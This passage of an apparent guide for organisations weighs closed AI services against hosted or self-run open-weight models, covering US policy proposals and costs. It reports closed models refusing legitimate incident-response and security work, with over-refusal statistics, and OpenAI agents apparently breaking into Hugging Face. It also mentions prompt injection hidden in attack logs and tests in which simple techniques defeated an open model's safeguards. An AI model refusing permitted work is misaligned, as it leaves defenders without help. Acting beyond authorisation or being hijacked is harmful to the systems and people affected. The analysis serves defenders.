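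The report makes 12 recommendations. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes a proposed ban on Chinese models in federal information systems and in work on federal contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the chairmen want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The US government classes healthcare as critical infrastructure, so the proposals could affect even private hospitals, depending on which functions count as sensitive.

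These recommendations are not binding, but contractors have reason to prepare for them. Under the proposed ban, a security firm that uses Kimi K3 to analyse malware for a federal agency would have to change models, even if its host were American and filtered every request. The firm could switch to an uncensored derivative of an American model on a host with no filter. The ban addresses dependence on China and possible hidden behaviour in Chinese models, but would do little about misuse by customers.

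A contractor may not know that it uses a Chinese model. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but the name doesn't show this. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen want a standard for establishing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. Customers can already ask a host for such a list. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

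### Proposals aimed at hosts

California came close to adopting a customer identification rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required operators of computing clusters to know their customers and to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. Cloud companies would also have had to monitor their customers' AI development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

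The checks in SB 1047 were about training and would be harder to apply to a host's many small customers. A workable rule might require identification only for the narrow set of tasks that a host's policy reserves for verified people. It would also need to handle requests that come through routers, because the host may see only the router's account.

**Screening duties.** A government could require hosts to test a model before offering it, filter requests, or both. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish best practices for security testing by cloud companies that serve models from untrusted developers. Hosts could ignore these practices, but a court might later use them to help decide what reasonable care means.

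Liability would put more pressure on hosts without requiring a particular filter. An article in War on the Rocks argues that nobody is currently responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models, and that Congress should extend software liability to their distribution. It acknowledges that dividing responsibility between platform and developer would be difficult. Hosts would probably respond to liability by blocking more requests, because victims of an attack could sue them, while researchers whose requests were refused would usually have no claim.

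**Removing models that fail a government assessment.** MacCarthy proposes mandatory safety reviews for open and closed models, and a ban on those that fail. Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to stop distributing or running the banned models. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy proposal on biological risk, would apply most of its interventions only if a government found that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk. The author hopes better safeguards will make these interventions unnecessary.

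Fast testing matters less for hosted models than for downloads, because downloaded copies spread within minutes, but a host can still withdraw a model months later. In Just Security, a former State Department employee who worked on AI diplomacy recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

A removal rule also has to define what counts as failing, because Kimi K3 might fail when tested alone but pass behind a good classifier. If the government banned the model itself, a host would gain nothing by building a filter. A rule that let hosts keep a risky model if they filtered it would reward careful hosts, but somebody would have to inspect each service, and inspect it again whenever it changed.

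### Objections to regulating hosts

The most common objection is that misuse would move offshore. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse material even though some people break those laws, and that a ban would make the models as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods on the dark web. He accepts that hosts outside American jurisdiction are a real problem and proposes working with China to deal with it.

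But ordinary users include the hospital's analyst. If a ban mostly discourages law-abiding customers, it takes tools from defenders and only inconveniences determined attackers. Like a host's own limits, a ban would work best for models as large as Kimi K3 and against attackers who lack the skill to find and pay a foreign host.

The strength of privacy objections depends on what the rule requires. A host can filter requests under a zero data retention policy, but monitoring customers over time would be much harder under that policy. If the law required monitoring, a hospital might have to choose between its patients' confidentiality and a lawful supplier. Identity checks would also create new sensitive records, such as a list of laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, which would be useful to a criminal.

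Compliance would cost small hosts proportionally more. A company with a tenth of a competitor's traffic has fewer flags to review, but it still needs someone who understands exploits and someone who understands virology. Lawmakers usually exempt companies below a size threshold, as the Kill Switch Act does. If they did this for hosts, blocked customers could move to a company just below the threshold. Shared classifiers or a common vetting service would reduce the cost without exempting small hosts.

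More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a broader case for open weights in a July 2026 letter. According to CBS News, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic didn't sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a blog post disagreeing that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

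Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that host open-weight models, and Anthropic competes with those companies. The signatories can also cite the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic can cite the biological misuse it detected on its own service. The letter opposes prohibition, which leaves room for rules on how hosts serve the models. Microsoft and Nvidia, both signatories, published their guidance on adding controls three months later.

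### Questions for a host

Because the law leaves most of these matters to the contract, a customer's lawyer should ask the host:

- Which company runs the model, in which country, and which law governs the contract?
- Which model is the service built on, who developed it, and will you tell us before you change it?
- Have you trained or altered the weights, and do you consider yourself the provider under the EU AI Act?
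- What information about our owners or users will you collect, and who else will see it?
- If a regulator orders the model's removal, how much notice will we get, and can we move to another model on the same terms?
- Who pays if a third party sues over an answer, or over an attack that used our account?
- When would you pass our requests to the authorities, and would you tell us?

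## Choosing between a closed service, a hosted model and a self-run model

Most customers can legally use a closed service, rent an open-weight model from a host or run one themselves. Hugging Face had to make that choice in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

### The break-in from the defenders' side

The agents were active from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the response. A language model that sorted security alerts helped flag the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

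Hugging Face first tried leading closed models. The work meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The disclosure did not name the models, but a longer report on 27 July did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that using the closed models was also slower and more expensive, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

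Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own infrastructure. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the second report by the consultancy noze, identifies the version as a compressed copy published by NVIDIA. Hugging Face used the model to undo the intruder's encryption, decode hidden files and build a tool for browsing the record. The company estimates that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

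OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containment and reconstruction with open models when the two teams connected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own models were behind the breach. The next day it announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. An ordinary applicant should not expect to get in as quickly, because OpenAI had caused this breach.

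The case is good evidence that filters on closed models can block a defender during incident response, and that an open-weight model from mid-2026 was capable enough for log analysis. It is weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Jernite credited the model with helping to contain it quickly, but Hugging Face's written account describes only analysis, and noze reports that the intruder's last action came after the security team cut network access. Nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.2's analysis with that of an unfiltered closed model. The case provides no evidence about third-party hosts because Hugging Face did not use one for this work.

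Anthropic has loosened its limits since July, and the first tier of its verification programme now covers incident response. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by vetting a capable model that they can run themselves.

### Five questions, in order

An organisation can save itself work by asking these questions in order, because an early answer often settles a later one.

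1. Does the work trigger the developers' limits? A refusal test on the organisation's own requests answers this better than its job titles do. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a software team that asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its own open-source project. Both refused. If the test finds few refusals and none of them urgent, the organisation can skip the next question.

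2. Can the organisation get vetted access in time? An incident responder needs it before the incident, since even Anthropic's fastest tier takes about two days. Approval does not remove every refusal. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview under an early programme for defenders, without the extra safeguards on public models. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model still pushed back on some legitimate security research. An approved organisation should therefore repeat its refusal test with the new access.

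3. May the data leave the organisation, and to which country? The nationality of a model does not determine where the data goes. Hugging Face's logs stayed on its own machines although a Chinese company had trained the model. Had it used Z.ai's own service, the same logs would have gone to Z.ai, and an American host would have received them instead if Hugging Face had rented the model there. Some organisations can remove names and passwords before sending a request. This is harder in forensic work, where the passwords an intruder stole are part of the evidence.

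4. Who must be able to see misuse by staff or intruders? On a closed service, the developer may notice that someone is using a stolen account to write exploits. A host with zero data retention is less likely to notice, and with a self-run model nobody outside the organisation can. Anthropic now offers a compromise. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. An organisation that has nobody to read its own logs has a strong reason to stay with a supplier that monitors.

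5. Does the organisation have the money and skill to run a model? This comes last because a self-run model is rarely the cheapest choice, so the earlier answers have to justify the expense.

The third question can override the rest. If the data is not allowed to leave the organisation and nobody can remove the sensitive parts, the organisation has to run its own model or do the work without one.

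### What it costs to run a Kimi K3-class model

A host charges by the token, while a rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Self-running therefore pays off only above a certain monthly volume:

break-even output = monthly cost of running the model / (output price + input price × tokens read per token written)

The table uses the output price that Fortune reported for Kimi K3 on hosted services, $15 per million tokens. The other prices are assumptions that a buyer should replace with current quotes: $3 per million input tokens, $3 or $5 an hour for each rented accelerator, and $10,000 a month for half an engineer's time. The rental cost is for 16 of the smaller accelerators running 730 hours a month. The purchase cost is Featherless's estimate of $740,000 spread over four years, plus $3,000 a month for power and space.

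| Way of running the model | Monthly cost | Break-even if the host charges only for output | Break-even if the model reads 10 tokens for each one it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 accelerators rented at $3 an hour | $45,040 | 3.0 billion output tokens | 1.0 billion output tokens |
| 16 accelerators rented at $5 an hour | $68,400 | 4.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Hardware bought for $740,000 | $28,417 | 1.9 billion | 0.6 billion |

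The last column is more realistic because agents and chat software reread long documents and earlier messages. In the first row, each million output tokens comes with 10 million input tokens, so the host's bill is $15 plus $30, or $45. Dividing $45,040 by $45 gives about 1,000 million output tokens a month.

Many hosts charge less for text they have recently processed. If such discounts lowered the average input price to $0.60, the break-even volume in the first row would rise to about 2.1 billion.

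The hardware must also be able to produce that much text. A billion output tokens a month means generating 381 tokens a second around the clock, while also reading ten times as many. If staff use the model for only 200 hours a month, the machines must generate almost 1,400 tokens a second during that time. An organisation should measure a rented server's speed before signing a long contract, since a server that cannot reach the break-even speed never pays for itself.

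The hospital's usage is far below these volumes. Suppose it sends 2,000 requests a day, each with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That comes to 600 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens a month, for which a host would charge $2,700. Renting the hardware would cost about 17 times as much, so it would make sense only if confidentiality or independence from suppliers were worth the extra $42,000 a month to the hospital.

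A software company whose agents scan code all day might reach a billion output tokens. But such work rarely needs the largest model, and the break-even volume is higher on a cheaper hosted model. At the $0.87 per million output tokens that Fortune reported for DeepSeek V4, $45,040 would buy almost 52 billion tokens.

A smaller model is also cheaper to self-run. The compressed GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face chose needs much less hardware than Kimi K3. Lorbus's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* describes a similar copy that takes up about 459 GB, a third of the original size, and runs on eight 96 GB graphics cards. At the same $3 an hour per card, those would cost $17,520 a month.

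### What moves to the customer

Token prices do not reflect the duties a customer takes on when it leaves a closed service. The table shows the usual arrangement, which a contract can change.

| Duty | Closed service | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Depends on the contract; some developers promise to cover certain claims | The host may make the customer cover claims by third parties | The organisation has no supplier to turn to for harmful answers |
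| Screening requests | The developer does it, and the customer puts up with its mistakes | The customer, unless the host runs a filter | The organisation |
| Logging | The developer may keep records; the customer needs its own for its own investigations | Under zero data retention, only the customer can keep the text | The organisation |
| Updates | The developer, sometimes in ways that change what it refuses | The host, after which the customer should test again | The organisation patches the software and decides when to replace the model |

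Liability is easiest to overlook when a model is free. NVIDIA (2026) distributes its compressed version of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use but disclaims any warranty and the publisher's liability. A company whose self-run model gives a harmful answer is unlikely to be able to pass any resulting claim on to NVIDIA or Z.ai.

Organisations that use hosted models tend to end up without logs. A buyer may choose zero data retention to protect its secrets, then find after an employee misuses the account that no record exists. It can avoid this by keeping its own logs, but then it has another store of sensitive text to protect.

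Closed services require the least update work from customers but also give them the least control over updates. Someone who runs their own model can keep the same version for years, which helps a laboratory repeat an old analysis. However, the model's knowledge becomes outdated, and the software around it still needs security patches.

### Three organisations

| | Security response team | Vaccine laboratory | Software company |
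|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work trigger limits? | Yes, often | Yes, often | Seldom, mainly when it scans its own code |
| Vetted access in time? | Only if it applies before an incident | Probably, since the work can wait | Rarely needed |
| May data leave? | Not logs that contain credentials | Published material may; unreleased sequences need a decision | Usually, under contract |
| Who should see misuse? | The head of security and an outside supplier | The biosafety officer and an outside supplier | A supplier is usually enough |
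| Money and skill to run a model? | For short periods | Probably not | Yes, but to little benefit |
| Decision | Closed service with vetted access, plus a tested open model on standby | Closed service with verification; a hosted model for blocked work that may leave | Whichever service is better value, plus an account with a host |

The hospital's security response team should apply for Anthropic's Defense Access now and use it for everyday work, such as explaining scripts and sorting alerts. The programme's data retention is acceptable for most of this work, but much less so for complete logs from a compromised server, which may include passwords that still work. For those logs, the team needs a model it can run itself. An ordinary host is a reasonable middle route for a single suspicious script that contains no patient data or credentials, and it is quicker to set up than the team's own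 server.

A firm that responds to incidents for other companies would decide differently. It needs separate approval for its clients' systems, and it may handle incidents every week. If it does, a permanent server for a smaller open model could be worth the cost, even though a host would be cheaper per token.

**The vaccine laboratory.** Early tests of Fable found high refusal rates, but they predate Anthropic's looser filters and the move to Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable refused about 35% of tasks, including science questions that its filter had flagged. Flagged requests could still go to a weaker model, and Vals AI published a second set of scores that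 included those answers.

The laboratory should first try Opus 5 directly, since Anthropic does not reroute biology requests sent to it, and apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program if the answers are too weak. An open-weight model may not be more helpful, because Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any closed model in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design test. A hosted model is worth adding only if it correctly answers the laboratory's blocked requests.

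Misuse by staff also matters more here than in the other two cases. An insider with laboratory training and access to pathogens needs less help than a stranger, so the laboratory benefits if both its supplier and its biosafety officer watch for patterns of misuse. If unreleased sequences may not leave the building, the laboratory can rent or buy hardware for that project alone.

**The software company** can choose between a closed service and a hosted model on price and quality, because most of its requests are unlikely to trigger a filter. Security work on its own product is the exception, though Anthropic's looser limits should now allow much of what the DeepLearning.AI team wanted. For the occasional blocked scan, the company can use a host with zero data retention, where an account costs nothing until someone uses it. It can do without vetted access and a standby server, but it should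 check its customers' contracts before relying on a Chinese model, because some public buyers may forbid them.

### Keeping a tested open model ready

The response team's decision follows the common proposal to use a closed service by default and keep an open model ready in case the service refuses. Hugging Face drew that lesson from its own experience. noze recommends that an incident response plan name the model staff should use when the usual one declines, and that staff test that model in advance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

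The arrangement provides the stronger model and the developer's monitoring on ordinary days, and a tool that no supplier can switch off. It depends on preparation, because staff who first download an unfamiliar model during a break-in have to choose a version, install the software and find hardware while the intruder may still be active. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download alone would take about three and a half hours for Kimi K3's files and about one hour for GLM-5.2's compressed files.

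The team has to test the exact copy it will use. Umans' *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* describes a public trial of a compressed GLM-5.2 for coding in the summer of 2026. The host served it at more than 200 tokens a second but found the quality too poor to keep offering it. Hugging Face successfully analysed logs with a model compressed in the same way. Compression may harm some tasks more than others, so the hospital should give its standby model the logs of an old, solved incident and check whether it finds what the investigators found.

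Logs also contain text that the attacker wrote, which could include instructions meant to mislead the model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to this kind of hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. This favours GLM-5.2 for forensic work, though the test was modest because it compared the model with its weakest competitors. The analysis agent should still have no access to live systems.

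Keeping a model on standby is cheap if the organisation rents hardware only when it needs it. At the assumed $3 an hour per accelerator, an eight-hour drill each month on eight accelerators costs $192, and five days of continuous use during an incident cost $2,880. With Kimi K3 on 16 accelerators, they would cost $384 and $5,760. A day or two of an engineer's time each month will usually cost more than the hardware.

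If the hospital rents, the rental company may have no free machines on the day unless the hospital has paid to reserve them, and the logs would be on someone else's machine. An organisation that cannot accept either of these has to keep its own server, which at the assumed rental rate costs as much in four days as a year of monthly drills. It should put the server on a separate network with separate accounts, because the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters and could have reached a model running in one of them.

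The team wants the standby model because it will probably refuse fewer requests than the everyday service. For the same reason, the organisation should restrict it to named responders and record their requests, including between incidents. Someone also has to replace the model as better ones appear and repeat the tests each time. An organisation that will not assign this work to anyone would do better to secure vetted access at two closed services, because an untested standby may fail when the everyday service does.

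### The case against switching

**Weaker models.** An organisation that replaces its closed service entirely, rather than keeping a second model in reserve, gives up some ability. When Cloudflare ran other leading models on its code in the same setup as Mythos Preview, they found many of the same flaws but tended to stop before combining minor ones into a working attack, which is how a defender proves that a flaw matters. Those models were not necessarily open-weight, but Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench also suggest this difference.

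This objection is becoming weaker in cybersecurity. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that Z.ai's newer model can build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An organisation that always needs the strongest tool should still stay with a closed service, but one that can wait half a year gives up less by choosing an open model. The older open models are already good enough for most hospital work, such as explaining a script.

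**Fewer safeguards against insiders.** Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never defeated Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has an interest in this conclusion. But GLM-5.3 refused no requests in Saebo and colleagues' independent test, so the difference in safeguards is probably real.

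An organisation that gives every employee access to an open-weight model also gives access to anyone who steals an employee's password. A closed service's filter might stop that person from writing an exploit against the organisation's own network. With an open-weight model, the organisation needs its own classifier and someone to read the alerts, or it should limit access to staff who need the model. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders.

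Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so choosing one can carry political risk. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes the July breach as a case where an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped with the defence. Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026). The listing restricts exports to Z.ai and does not in itself forbid anyone to download its models, but it shows how the US government regards the firm.

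The rules could become stricter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several more Chinese AI laboratories to the list in 2025, and the House chairmen's report recommends removing Chinese models from sensitive systems. But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in July that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". A buyer cannot know which view will prevail during a three-year contract, so it should estimate how much work it would take to replace the model. Replacing a hosted model with a standard interface may take only a few days and a new refusal test, while moving a product that depends on a specially trained version could take months.

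Closed American services also carry political risk. Fable 5 was suddenly shut down in June (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*) and returned on 1 July, after US export controls had applied to it (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A defender who relied only on Fable would have been without it for at least two weeks. The model came back with a stricter filter, eight days before the agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

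A standby model protects against both kinds of risk only if no single decision can remove both it and the everyday service. For most hospitals in the United States, an American closed service with a downloaded Chinese model in reserve meets that condition. A federal contractor that might have to give up Chinese models should instead keep an American open-weight model in reserve, such as gpt-oss, after testing it on old logs to confirm that it can do the work.
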